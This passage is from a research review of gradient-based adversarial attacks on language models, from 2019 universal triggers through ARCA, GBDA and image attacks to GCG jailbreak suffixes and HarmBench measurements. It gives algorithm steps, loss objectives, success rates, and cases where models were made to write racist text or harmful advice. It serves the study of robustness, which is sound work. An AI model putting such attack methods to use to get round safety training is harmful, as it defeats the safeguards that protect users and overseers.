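where ∇L is the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to e. L(e) is the same for every candidate, so the most promising replacement is the one with the lowest (e′ − e)ᵀ∇L. Once the attacker has ∇L, scoring the whole vocabulary takes one simple multiplication of vectors per token, which is cheaper than running the model even once. Wallace and colleagues adapted this estimate from HotFlip, an earlier attack on text classifiers.

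The loss is not really a straight line, and two embeddings may be far apart, so the search uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Fill the trigger with a repeated word such as "the" and attach it to every text in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient at each position and score every token in the vocabulary.
3. Moving from left to right, try the best-scoring tokens in each position (20 for film reviews, 100 for GPT-2), run the model with each, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
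4. Repeat with further batches until the trigger stops improving.

For question answering, Wallace and colleagues kept the five best partial triggers at each position instead of one, which helped considerably.

This invented example of a single swap uses two-dimensional embeddings, though real ones have hundreds of dimensions. The current token is "the", its embedding e is (1, 0), and the average loss is 2.0. The batch contains two positive reviews, whose gradients are (0.6, −1.0) and (0.2, −0.6), so ∇L is their average, (0.4, −0.8).

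| Candidate | e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2 | 1.5 |
| river | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 | 1.3 |
| spoon | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | −0.4 + 0.8 = +0.4 | not tried |

With a shortlist of two, the search runs the model with "lamp" and then with "river". The estimate ranked "lamp" first, but "river" gives the lower measured loss, so "river" replaces "the". If L is the negative logarithm of the probability, the typical probability of "negative" has risen from about 14% to 27%. The search then moves to the next position.

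This procedure does not reward grammatical text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, a 2026 paper that builds on the method, attributes the nonsensical results to the search updating each token separately.

### Wrong labels and planted answers

Three trigger words cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express sentiment, because the search could otherwise have inserted criticism of the film. Accuracy fell further with longer triggers, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.

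On natural language inference, placing a single trigger word in front of the statement to be judged sharply reduced accuracy on pairs where the statement followed from the text. With the best trigger word, accuracy on these pairs fell from about 89% to under 0.2% for both models used in the search, and from 90.9% to 0.5% for a third model not used in the search.

This transfer is less surprising given that all three models shared the same training data, in which the best trigger word was also the word most strongly associated with the label "contradiction". Wallace and colleagues could do nearly as well without gradients by picking words with a strong statistical link to that label. The models had learned a shortcut from one dataset, and an assistant's refusals need not depend on anything similar. The trigger word was also negative, so it may have changed the meaning of some statements, in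 which case the new label was not clearly wrong.

For question answering, Wallace and colleagues placed the trigger at the start of the passage. It contained a false answer surrounded by other tokens, and an attack succeeded only if the model returned exactly that answer. For "why" questions, the false answer was a phrase about killing Americans. The table gives the share of questions on which the attack succeeded.

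| Question | Number of questions | Planted answer alone | Full trigger | Full trigger on three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2–49.7% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 4.2–21.9% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 5.9–9.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions. This figure comes from one of the other models, after Wallace and colleagues had queried it repeatedly to find which tokens they could remove from the trigger.

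Some of the apparent transfer also occurs without the full trigger. On one of the other models, the planted date alone succeeded on 19.2% of "when" questions, compared with 20.8% for the full trigger. These models tended to pick any phrase of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to its question word, the attack on the original model succeeded on at least 96% of questions of every type.

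### GPT-2

GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so an attack on it can't aim to change a predicted label, as it would with a classifier. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce them. They aimed to elicit a type of content because no trigger could force the same sentence after every possible input. The search used the probability of the thirty statements as a differentiable proxy for "racist text".

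They ran the search on the version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, generated 100 samples from the trigger, and labelled them by hand. Of these, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger includes the name of a racial group, but that name alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples. Wallace and colleagues then gave the same trigger to the version with 345 million parameters, and 58 of 100 samples were explicitly racist. (The full breakdown for the smaller model adds up to 110%, so at least one of its figures is wrong.)

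A difference of five samples in a hundred could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the larger model, because the search had targeted the smaller one. Still, tripling the model's size gave little protection against a trigger found using the smaller model. Calling the trigger "universal" is harder to justify here than for the classifiers, because all 200 samples came from the trigger alone. The paper gives examples of triggers followed by a user's text, but no count.

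Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, tested the method on four topics other than racism: vaccine safety, climate change, the shape of the Earth, and the PizzaGate conspiracy theory. For each topic they used sets of target statements that supported a claim, opposed it or did both, and found 50 triggers for each set. The average share of samples on the intended topic ranged from 6%, for statements that the Earth is round, to 88%, for statements that vaccines are safe. The best trigger in every set produced text on the intended topic in at least 50% of samples.

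Controlling which side the text took was harder. Triggers built from statements denying human-caused climate change still tended to produce text that accepted it.

After ChatGPT's release, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues returned to the method in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), though they still tested models without refusal training. They ran a new search against DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and found five trigger tokens that cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. Ten tokens cut it to 0.4%. The LSTM had kept 13% with ten words, so pretraining gave no obvious protection, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways. Subhash and colleagues also gave the old GPT-2 trigger, unchanged, to OPT-350M, a text generator from Meta with 350 million parameters, and it too produced racist text. Only 6 of the 24 possible orders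 of the trigger's words led to coherent racist output.

They suggest that a trigger works as a compressed version of its target text. Inside GPT-2, the racist trigger's representation was close to those of racist sentences and further from those of positive sentences about racial groups. The flat-Earth and anti-vaccination triggers, however, were close to sentences on both sides of the argument, and the text they produced also took both sides. This fits what Heidenreich and Williams found. If a trigger mainly sets the subject, it does something a jailbreak seldom needs. A forbidden request already names its subject, and the jailbreak has to change what the assistant does with that request.

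### Goading dialogue systems

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, had already used a similar gradient-guided search on small dialogue systems. They wrote a list of 1,000 malicious replies, such as insults and threats, and searched for an input that would produce each one. They did not require the input to resemble a real message, because they thought a helpful system should never reply this way, whatever the user types.

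The results depended on what counted as success. When systems trained on technical-support chats or telephone conversations always chose their most probable next word, the search found no input that produced a malicious reply. A weak search was probably not the only reason, because the same search could recover 65–83% of the support system's ordinary replies under the same rule. Under a looser test, a malicious reply passed if the system gave it at least as high an average word probability as it typically gave real replies. For the support system, 54–58% of the listed malicious replies passed. A system that samples its words could therefore produce such replies occasionally, even if its usual answer was harmless.

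Other studies used people as attackers. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), the goal was still to change a classifier's label. Crowd workers wrote offensive messages that a BERT-base classifier would mark as safe, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. Over three rounds, the workers used little profanity and relied more on negation and figures of speech. The final classifier scored 67.6 out of 100 at spotting such messages, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of offensive messages written without trying to fool a classifier. The study used only one model size, so it doesn't show the effect of scale.

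Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to what chatbots write in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, which they published the following year as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*. Crowd workers tried to goad a chatbot into an unsafe reply during 14-turn conversations. They succeeded more often later in a conversation, apparently because they had learned that bot's weaknesses. Xu and colleagues set aside 180 of these conversations as a fixed test set and had people judge how each system continued them. BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, replied safely 55.0% of the time, and the large version of GPT-2 did so 59.4% of the time.

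Good behaviour in ordinary conversation was a poor guide to behaviour under attack. BlenderBot started as a model trained only on Reddit discussions and was then trained further on more polite conversations. In ordinary chat, an automatic classifier flagged 8.1% of the Reddit model's replies as offensive, compared with 1.8% of BlenderBot's. But on the hostile conversations, the Reddit model replied safely 57.2% of the time, slightly more often than BlenderBot.

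Xu and colleagues compared two sizes of a classifier for detecting unsafe messages, both trained on the same data, but did not run a controlled comparison of chatbot sizes. On the messages from Dinan and colleagues' workers, increasing the classifier from 256 million to 622 million parameters raised its score from 80.4 to 85.9. On the hostile chatbot conversations, the two sizes scored about the same, 61.0 and 60.7. Adding similar conversations to the larger classifier's training data raised its score on them to 80.8. Using that classifier as a filter raised BlenderBot's rate of safe replies to 94.4%, though the filter had been trained on the same kind of attack used in the test.

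### Toxic continuations at two extremes of size

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) covers the widest range of sizes. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the web, gave language models the first half of each, and drew 25 continuations, without searching for attacks. An automated tool scored the continuations for toxicity, and the measure was the chance that at least one of the 25 would be toxic.

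For harmless openings, this chance was 48% for the smallest GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3, which has about 1,400 times as many parameters. For openings that were already toxic, it was 88% and 87%. GPT-1 is about the same size as the smallest GPT-2 but reached 60% on harmless openings, and Gehman and colleagues point to the high toxicity of the books it was trained on. They also compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and concluded that size had a minor effect. The two differed by at most two points with either kind of opening, but with no opening the medium version was toxic more often, 45% against 33%.

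So a much larger model did not write toxic text less often, which is good evidence that making a model larger does not by itself lead it to avoid such text. The openings came from ordinary web pages, so the result applies to typical inputs and provides little evidence about worst-case robustness.

### What GPT-2 could and could not foreshadow

The big difference from jailbreaking is that GPT-2 had no refusals to overcome. An attacker who wanted hateful text didn't need a trigger, because a hateful opening usually worked, as Gehman and colleagues' figure of 88% shows. The 63% success rate therefore doesn't indicate how hard it would be to undo training that taught a model to decline.

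Xu and colleagues trained a version of BlenderBot to change the subject when a conversation became offensive, the closest thing to refusal training in this work. It replied safely to 75.6% of the hostile conversations, up from 55.0%. This suggested that such training would help but leave many failures. However, they tested the new version only on a fixed set of conversations and did not run a gradient-guided search against it.

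The trigger work anticipated the form of some later jailbreaks. It showed that meaningless strings can control a model and that one string can work on many inputs, although the counts for this come from classifiers and question answering. Strings found on one model could also work on another, but success rates varied widely and the models often shared training data. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) cites the trigger paper and applies the approach to chat assistants. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that transfer among 13 open chat models was inconsistent.

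## The older attacks tried on chat models in June 2023

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether attacks like those on GPT-2 would still work on a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. ChatGPT had been out for about seven months, and users had already jailbroken it by hand, for example by posing as researchers who needed samples of what a model should not say. It was still unclear whether the automatic searches from the older literature could also jailbreak a chat model.

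### GBDA and ARCA

Carlini and colleagues chose two white-box searches. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, designed GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack, to flip labels. An attacker can't nudge a word slightly in the direction of the gradient, so GBDA adjusts probabilities instead. For each position i in the text, it keeps a probability π_ij for every token j in the vocabulary, and it gives the model a blend of all their embeddings:

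e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij e(j).

A small change in the probabilities now produces a small change in the loss, so ordinary gradient descent works. The attacker then draws real tokens from the probabilities and checks whether they fool the model. They may not, because the search optimised blends of tokens and the model now receives single tokens.

This worked very well against classifiers. Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-2 Yelp review classifier, cutting its accuracy from 97.8% to 2.9% while keeping the altered reviews close in meaning to the originals.

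*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, or Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. ARCA was three months old in June 2023, but it belongs with the older attacks because it extends the trigger search and Jones and colleagues developed it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two text generators without refusal training. Like the trigger search, it replaces one token at a time and uses a gradient estimate to shortlist replacements.

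The two methods differ in where they take the gradient. The trigger search takes it at the current token, and the estimate gets worse for candidates far from that token. ARCA puts k random tokens in the position, one after another, and averages the k gradients:

score(v) = (1/k) Σ_j e_vᵀ∇_j,

where e_v is the embedding of the candidate v and ∇_j is the gradient of the attacker's objective with the j-th random token in place. A higher score is better, since ARCA maximises its objective.

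Eliciting particular words was much harder than flipping labels. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 write a given toxic phrase of three tokens, and every method failed more than half the time. Some phrases may be impossible to elicit, so they also measured success on only the phrases that at least one search had produced. On these, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and GBDA 4%. A label flip succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label from a short list, whereas here GPT-2 had to output three specific tokens in a row, each from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

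### Fixed tokens before the reply

Jones and colleagues let the attacker control all the text up to the point where the model starts writing. A chat application does not allow this. It puts fixed markers around each message to show who is speaking, and after the user's message it adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. With X for the attacker's text, the search is for an X that makes

Gen(P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post)

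toxic, where ‖ joins pieces of text. P_pre is whatever comes before the attacker's text, such as earlier messages, and P_post is whatever comes after it, including the last marker. In the older set-up P_post was empty.

Carlini and colleagues argue that control over the last tokens before the reply makes an attack much easier. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's hidden states at the markers that open the assistant's turn strongly indicate whether the content is harmful, more clearly than those at the last word the model has written. The markers may be an obstacle to attacks for this reason too.

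Each test began with a harmless conversation from Open Assistant, a public collection of exchanges between people and an assistant. The researchers cut the conversation off after a random number of rounds. The attack could change up to 30 tokens, placed before or after the user's question. It tried to make the model produce a piece of toxic text, one to three tokens long, from the list Jones and colleagues had used. The model always output its most probable next token, and an attack succeeded if the target text appeared anywhere in the reply.

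### Aiming for the first words

An attacker would ideally search for a prompt whose whole reply is harmful. But the reply doesn't exist until the model has written it, one token at a time, and many different replies would do. Carlini and colleagues therefore picked a short harmful string t, with tokens t_1 to t_j, and searched for a prompt that made the reply likely to begin with it:

log p(t | prompt) = Σ_i log p(t_i | prompt, t_1 … t_{i−1}).

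Because the attacker knows t in advance, the model can compute all j terms in a single pass. Judging a full 200-token reply would take 200 passes, and the attacker would have to trace gradients back through all of them.

An attack can target only the opening of a reply because models tend to continue as they have begun. Carlini and colleagues found that once a reply started with harmful text, the model went on producing it without further help from the attacker. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) later offered the explanation that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens, so after a compliant opening the model behaves much as it would have without that training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as a known weakness of current models and proposes a training method that avoids it.

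The substitution sometimes fails. In one test Vicuna, a chat model, swore at the user as intended, then wrote that it was kidding and that its programming required politeness. A search can also miss a successful attack, because a model might answer the question without ever giving the chosen opening. Carlini pointed this out in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, and called such objectives "hacks".

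### Vicuna resisted both attacks

The researchers tested three models. GPT-2 had no training as an assistant. LLaMA was a newer language model from Meta without safety training. Vicuna was a version of LLaMA that its makers had fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, so it had picked up ChatGPT's manners second-hand. The table shows the share of test cases in which the model wrote the target text. (The paper does not give the number of cases.)

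| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues describe both attacks as largely ineffective, which is true of GBDA and of both attacks on Vicuna. But ARCA did well against the two models without safety training when its tokens came after the question. In that position, its success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, which suggests that fine-tuning made toxic replies much harder to reach. When the attack came before the question, the rate was 2% on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna, so fine-tuning showed no benefit.

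The position of ARCA's tokens had a large effect, as moving them from one side of the question to the other raised the attack's success rate on LLaMA thirtyfold. The effect of the chat markers is less clear, because the researchers did not repeat the experiment without them. They say the low success rates are unsurprising, since ARCA had succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 even with full control of the prompt. But in their own experiment, it succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 with the markers in place. The difference is probably due to length, as Jones and colleagues had used prompts of only two to eight tokens in the earlier tests.

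### A test with known solutions

In slides on this work, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) gave two possible explanations for the result on Vicuna: "The attack is bad" or "The alignment worked". The percentages alone can't distinguish between them.

Researchers working on image classifiers had faced the same problem. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test for weak attacks. The test alters a defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists near every test image, then runs the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak, and its earlier failure against the real defence is no evidence of robustness. The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 with better attacks,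 and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

Carlini and colleagues built an equivalent test for text using brute force:

1. Take a short piece of text p from Wikipedia.
2. Put many different token sequences s in front of it, trying all of them if possible and a million random ones if not.
3. Record what GPT-2 writes after each combined text.
4. Choose as the target a continuation q that appears very rarely, about once in a million sequences.
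5. Give the attack p and q, and have it search for any sequence that produces q.

Their example is p = "Barack". GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama", whatever text comes before. But if the preceding text is "The first name [", GPT-2 is likely to close the bracket instead, so the target q is "]". The attack succeeds if it finds any sequence with the same effect, even if it isn't "The first name [". The attacker can't change "Barack", which sits between the attacker's tokens and the output, much as the chat markers do.

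Brute force has already found at least one solution to every test, and most tests should have many. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so if one in a million works, a test has roughly 2,500 solutions.

Even so, the attacks failed most of the time. The researchers first allowed them 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, then repeated the tests with higher limits.

| Tokens allowed | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
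|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

An attacker guessing at random would match ARCA's 11.1% after about 118,000 guesses, because 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^118,000 ≈ 0.111.

A rough calculation shows what this does to the result on Vicuna. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a working prompt exists for a particular toxic word. If ARCA would find an existing prompt 11.1% of the time, its failure lowers that estimate only to

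0.5 × 0.889 / (0.5 × 0.889 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The 11.1% may be too low. The brute-force tests used deliberately rare outputs, and ARCA had succeeded on toxic words in 84% of cases against the same GPT-2. If its 61% success rate on LLaMA is a better guide, a failure on Vicuna lowers the estimated chance that a prompt exists to 28%. That is real evidence that Vicuna is robust, but it is far from showing that no prompt exists.

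The control also does not show that Vicuna had a weakness for a stronger attack to find. Carlini and colleagues ran it only on GPT-2, because brute force took too much compute on larger models, and the targets were harmless. They argue that an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to do better on a hard one. This is reasonable, but it is about the strength of the attacks.

### Attacks through images

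Evidence of such a weakness came from models that accept pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another component converts them into vectors that the language model processes alongside the embeddings of the user's words. Every step from pixel to reply is differentiable, so the attacker can start with random noise and use gradient descent to adjust all the pixels at once until the reply begins with the chosen harmful text.

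Carlini and colleagues did this for up to 500 steps on three open systems, one of them in two versions. The attack succeeded every time on all four models. The table also gives the average distortion, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.

| Model | Success rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| Mini GPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
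| Mini GPT-4, with human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but by these figures attacks on it needed a third to a fifth as much image distortion. The difference matters little in practice, because an attacker can send a heavily distorted image.

The adversarial images also affected more than the opening words of the model's replies. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, Mini GPT-4 normally wrote a polite complaint about noise, but with the image it wrote a page of abuse. It normally refused to explain how to get away with murder, but with the image it complied. Its advice was poor, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the model's limited ability.

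Mini GPT-4 contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, yet attacks using a hostile image succeeded every time, while attacks on Vicuna using 30 tokens of hostile text failed in more than nine cases out of ten. (The paper's appendix links its text-only "Vicuna" to StableVicuna, a related model from Stability AI, so the two Vicunas may not be identical.) From these results and the brute-force test, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search might find text that makes an aligned model produce harmful output.

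An attack that works through images may not work through text, because an adversarial image can give the language model vectors that match no word in its vocabulary, and there may be no text with the same effect. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) made a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat by adjusting the embeddings directly, without an image. It produced the desired response to every request they tested, but the altered embeddings again corresponded to no words. Carlini conceded in his talk that text might be easier to defend, because an attacker can adjust something like a million numbers in an image but can only choose tokens in a prompt. He worried, however, that nobody could tell whether a defence for text had worked.

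An attacker who can only choose tokens still has about 10¹³⁵ ways to fill 30 positions from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of LLaMA's, and Vicuna would have to resist all of them.

### How far a test with toxic words can go

In most of this experiment, the user asked a harmless question from an ordinary conversation, and the attack had to make the model write an unrelated toxic word. This may well be harder than getting an assistant to answer a question it would otherwise refuse, because the target doesn't fit the conversation. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* supports this suspicion. It tested AutoPrompt, a gradient-based search from 2020 that Jones and colleagues had found weaker than ARCA. AutoPrompt made Vicuna produce an exact harmful string in only 25 of 100 cases, but got it to comply with 95 of 100 harmful requests when the target was a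 reply that began by agreeing. The age of the tools alone therefore can't explain the failure in June 2023. The choice of target probably mattered too, and the amount of computing used for each search may have as well.

Checking whether a reply contains a word is also a crude way to score an attack, because the model may use the word and then apologise or take it back. The researchers read a sample of the replies and found fewer than ten like this. Most successes were genuine, but the attacks succeeded so rarely on Vicuna that a few doubtful cases could make up a noticeable part of its 8%.

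The study provides very little evidence about the effect of model size. LLaMA was harder to attack than GPT-2, but it was also newer and had different training data, and the study didn't test any model in two sizes. Jones and colleagues had taken 100 prompts that led GPT-2 to write toxic comments and given them to the much larger GPT-3, which wrote something toxic in response to 20. They didn't search for new prompts against GPT-3, so this again tests only whether attacks transfer between models.

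Vicuna was the only text model with safety training, and it got that training by imitating ChatGPT, which is a poor substitute for the training that large companies gave their own assistants. If both attacks had worked on Vicuna, one could not have concluded that they would work on GPT-4. Vicuna's resistance was more surprising than its failure would have been, because one would expect a small imitation to be among the easier assistants to break.

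### Two forecasts from the same literature

In June 2023, the ARCA and GBDA results suggested that ordinary safety training was a good defence against automatic attacks on text, if these were the best attacks available. Carlini and colleagues say as much about the attacks that existed then. But the history of adversarial examples gave reason to expect otherwise, because stronger attacks had eventually broken most published defences. That expectation proved right about a month later, when the search introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests.

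The successful forecast that attacks would break Vicuna was based on the long record of broken defences and the ease of the image attacks. The failed attacks left the question open, because attacks that weak could fail whether or not Vicuna was robust. Most of the broken defences were for image classifiers, but they had been designed to withstand attack. Vicuna's training had not, so Vicuna was even less likely to hold up.

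This reasoning applied equally to every chat model in 2023. It was a good reason to expect that a thorough search would break any one of them, but it gave no way to tell which would take the most effort to break.

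## GCG and HarmBench: the older search improved and measured against its ancestors

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search that broke Vicuna in July 2023, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They acknowledge that very similar versions of its components already existed and credit its success to how they combined them. Comparing GCG with its pre-chat predecessors therefore gives some idea of how close those methods had come to working on assistants.

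### AutoPrompt, a search built to study BERT

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) is GCG's closest ancestor, but its purpose was to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had learned in pretraining, not to attack them. It turned each task into a sentence with a blank. For film reviews, the model received the review, a few extra tokens and a blank, and some words in the blank counted as "positive" and others as "negative".

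RoBERTa labelled 85.2% of the reviews correctly with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand, and 91.4% with tokens found by an automatic search. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. The best tokens for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which few people would have thought of.

Shin and colleagues adapted AutoPrompt's search from the gradient-guided token search for universal triggers, but used it to make the right label more likely instead of a wrong one. Both searches work on one token position at a time.

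### What GCG changed

GCG leaves the user's forbidden request as it is and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long. Write x for the request, s for the suffix and t for the opening words that the attacker wants in the reply. The search minimises

L(s) = −log p(t | x ‖ s),

so, like the searches of June 2023, it tries to make the reply begin with t.

The first change is the choice of t. Carlini and colleagues had aimed for a toxic phrase unrelated to the conversation. GCG aims for a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a description of what the user asked for. The restatement matters because if the target were only "Sure", a suffix that told the assistant to forget the question and tell a joke would score well.

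GCG also considers swaps at all 20 positions in each step. It uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacement tokens for each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 of these at random, runs the model with each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. AutoPrompt may run the model just as many times per step, but it picks one position first and tests swaps only there.

Suppose the loss is 2.0. The best swap in position 3 would lower it to 1.9, and the best swap in position 11 would lower it to 1.4. If AutoPrompt is working on position 3, it can only lower the loss to 1.9. GCG compares swaps from all positions, so it can lower the loss to 1.4 if the position 11 swap is in its random sample. Over 500 steps, such differences can add up.

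The last change lets one suffix serve many requests and several models. The search then minimises the sum

Σ_m Σ_j L_{m,j}(s),

where m runs over the models and j over the requests. Wallace and colleagues had averaged over film reviews in much the same way. Zou and colleagues found it better to start with a single request and add the next one only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. They also limited the size of each request's gradient before adding them up.

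### The success rates of 2023

To test the changes, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. The table compares AutoPrompt with GCG on two open models, and each figure is based on 100 cases. For the last column, the researchers used the search to build one suffix on 25 requests, then tested it on 100 others.

| Model and search | Exact harmful string | Suffix made for each request | One suffix, new requests |
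|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B, GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

AutoPrompt jailbroke Vicuna almost as well as GCG did. Llama 2, which Meta had put through several rounds of training against human attackers, was harder to jailbreak. On that model, GCG's comparison of token substitutions across all positions more than doubled the success rate of a single suffix used for many requests.

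Oddly, a shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for each request. This may be chance, since there were few runs and a later, larger comparison found the opposite. The success on "new" requests is also less impressive than it looks, because many AdvBench requests are near-copies of one another. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted only 58 distinct behaviours among the 500, and Meade and colleagues found that 25 of the requests contain the word "bomb".

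The result that attracted the most attention came from attacks on commercial assistants, whose weights the researchers did not have. They built suffixes using two similar open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 requests to each assistant.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With one suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
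| With any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the bottom row, a request counts as broken if at least one of the suffixes worked. PaLM 2 had eight chances to fail with each prompt instead of one. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. All five assistants are long out of date.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the OpenAI models were vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies. They also found that a longer search could make transfer worse. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the open models was still slowly improving. The suffix was apparently becoming fitted to peculiarities of the open models.

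### HarmBench puts the generations side by side

These numbers were hard to compare with those of other attacks because researchers used different requests, judges and reply lengths. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Reply length alone could change a reported success rate by up to 30%, because the common judges checked for refusal phrases, which a longer reply is more likely to contain.

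HarmBench fixes these choices. Its 510 harmful behaviours include 200 "standard" requests that need no further material, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context, and 110 that come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, always taking the model's most probable reply and cutting it off at 512 tokens.

HarmBench judges replies to all but the copyright requests with a Llama 2 13B model trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. This judge agreed with people on 94.5% of replies to standard requests, compared with 71.1% for the refusal-phrase check used with AdvBench. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) confirms on newer open models that refusal-phrase checks greatly overstate GCG's success. The HarmBench judge counts any clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the resulting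 code has errors. The score therefore measures a model's willingness to comply rather than its ability, and a high score need not mean that the attacker got anything useful.

The table gives success rates on the 200 standard requests. The last column gives the average across the 19 open models on which all four searches were run. One of these is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained specifically against GCG.

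| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Average of 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 21.5% | 0.0% | 29.6% |
| Universal triggers (2019) | 19.5% | 3.0% | 35.7% |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | 75.5% | 17.0% | 54.9% |
| GBDA (2021) | 16.3% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| GCG (2023) | 90.0% | 34.5% | 69.1% |

On Vicuna, universal triggers and GBDA did slightly worse than plain requests. On Llama 2, triggers succeeded 6 times in 200 and GBDA never did. AutoPrompt, however, still worked well on chat models. On Llama 2 it had a higher success rate than every HarmBench attack outside the GCG family, including PAIR (7.5%) and a set of human-written jailbreaks (0.1%).

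But the older trigger search did better on other models than on these two. On Koala 13B, another imitation of commercial assistants, triggers raised the success rate from 29.5% to 75.5%, and on Baichuan 2 13B from 12.5% to 66.0%. Triggers worked on Baichuan even though its developers had given it extensive safety training. AutoPrompt backfired on Orca 2 13B, which complied with 44.0% of plain requests but only 29.5% of those with an AutoPrompt suffix. The gibberish in a suffix can apparently confuse a model that would otherwise have answered.

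For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues adapted triggers, AutoPrompt and GBDA using what Zou and colleagues had learned, so that each method optimised a suffix towards an agreeing reply. The table therefore mostly compares ways of searching for such a suffix, rather than the methods as first published. The comparison may still be unfair to triggers, because the HarmBench version updates each token once, whereas Wallace and colleagues kept going until the trigger stopped improving. The table also omits ARCA, the stronger of the two searches that had struggled against Vicuna in June 2023. ARCA's code did not give good results for targets of more than a few tokens.

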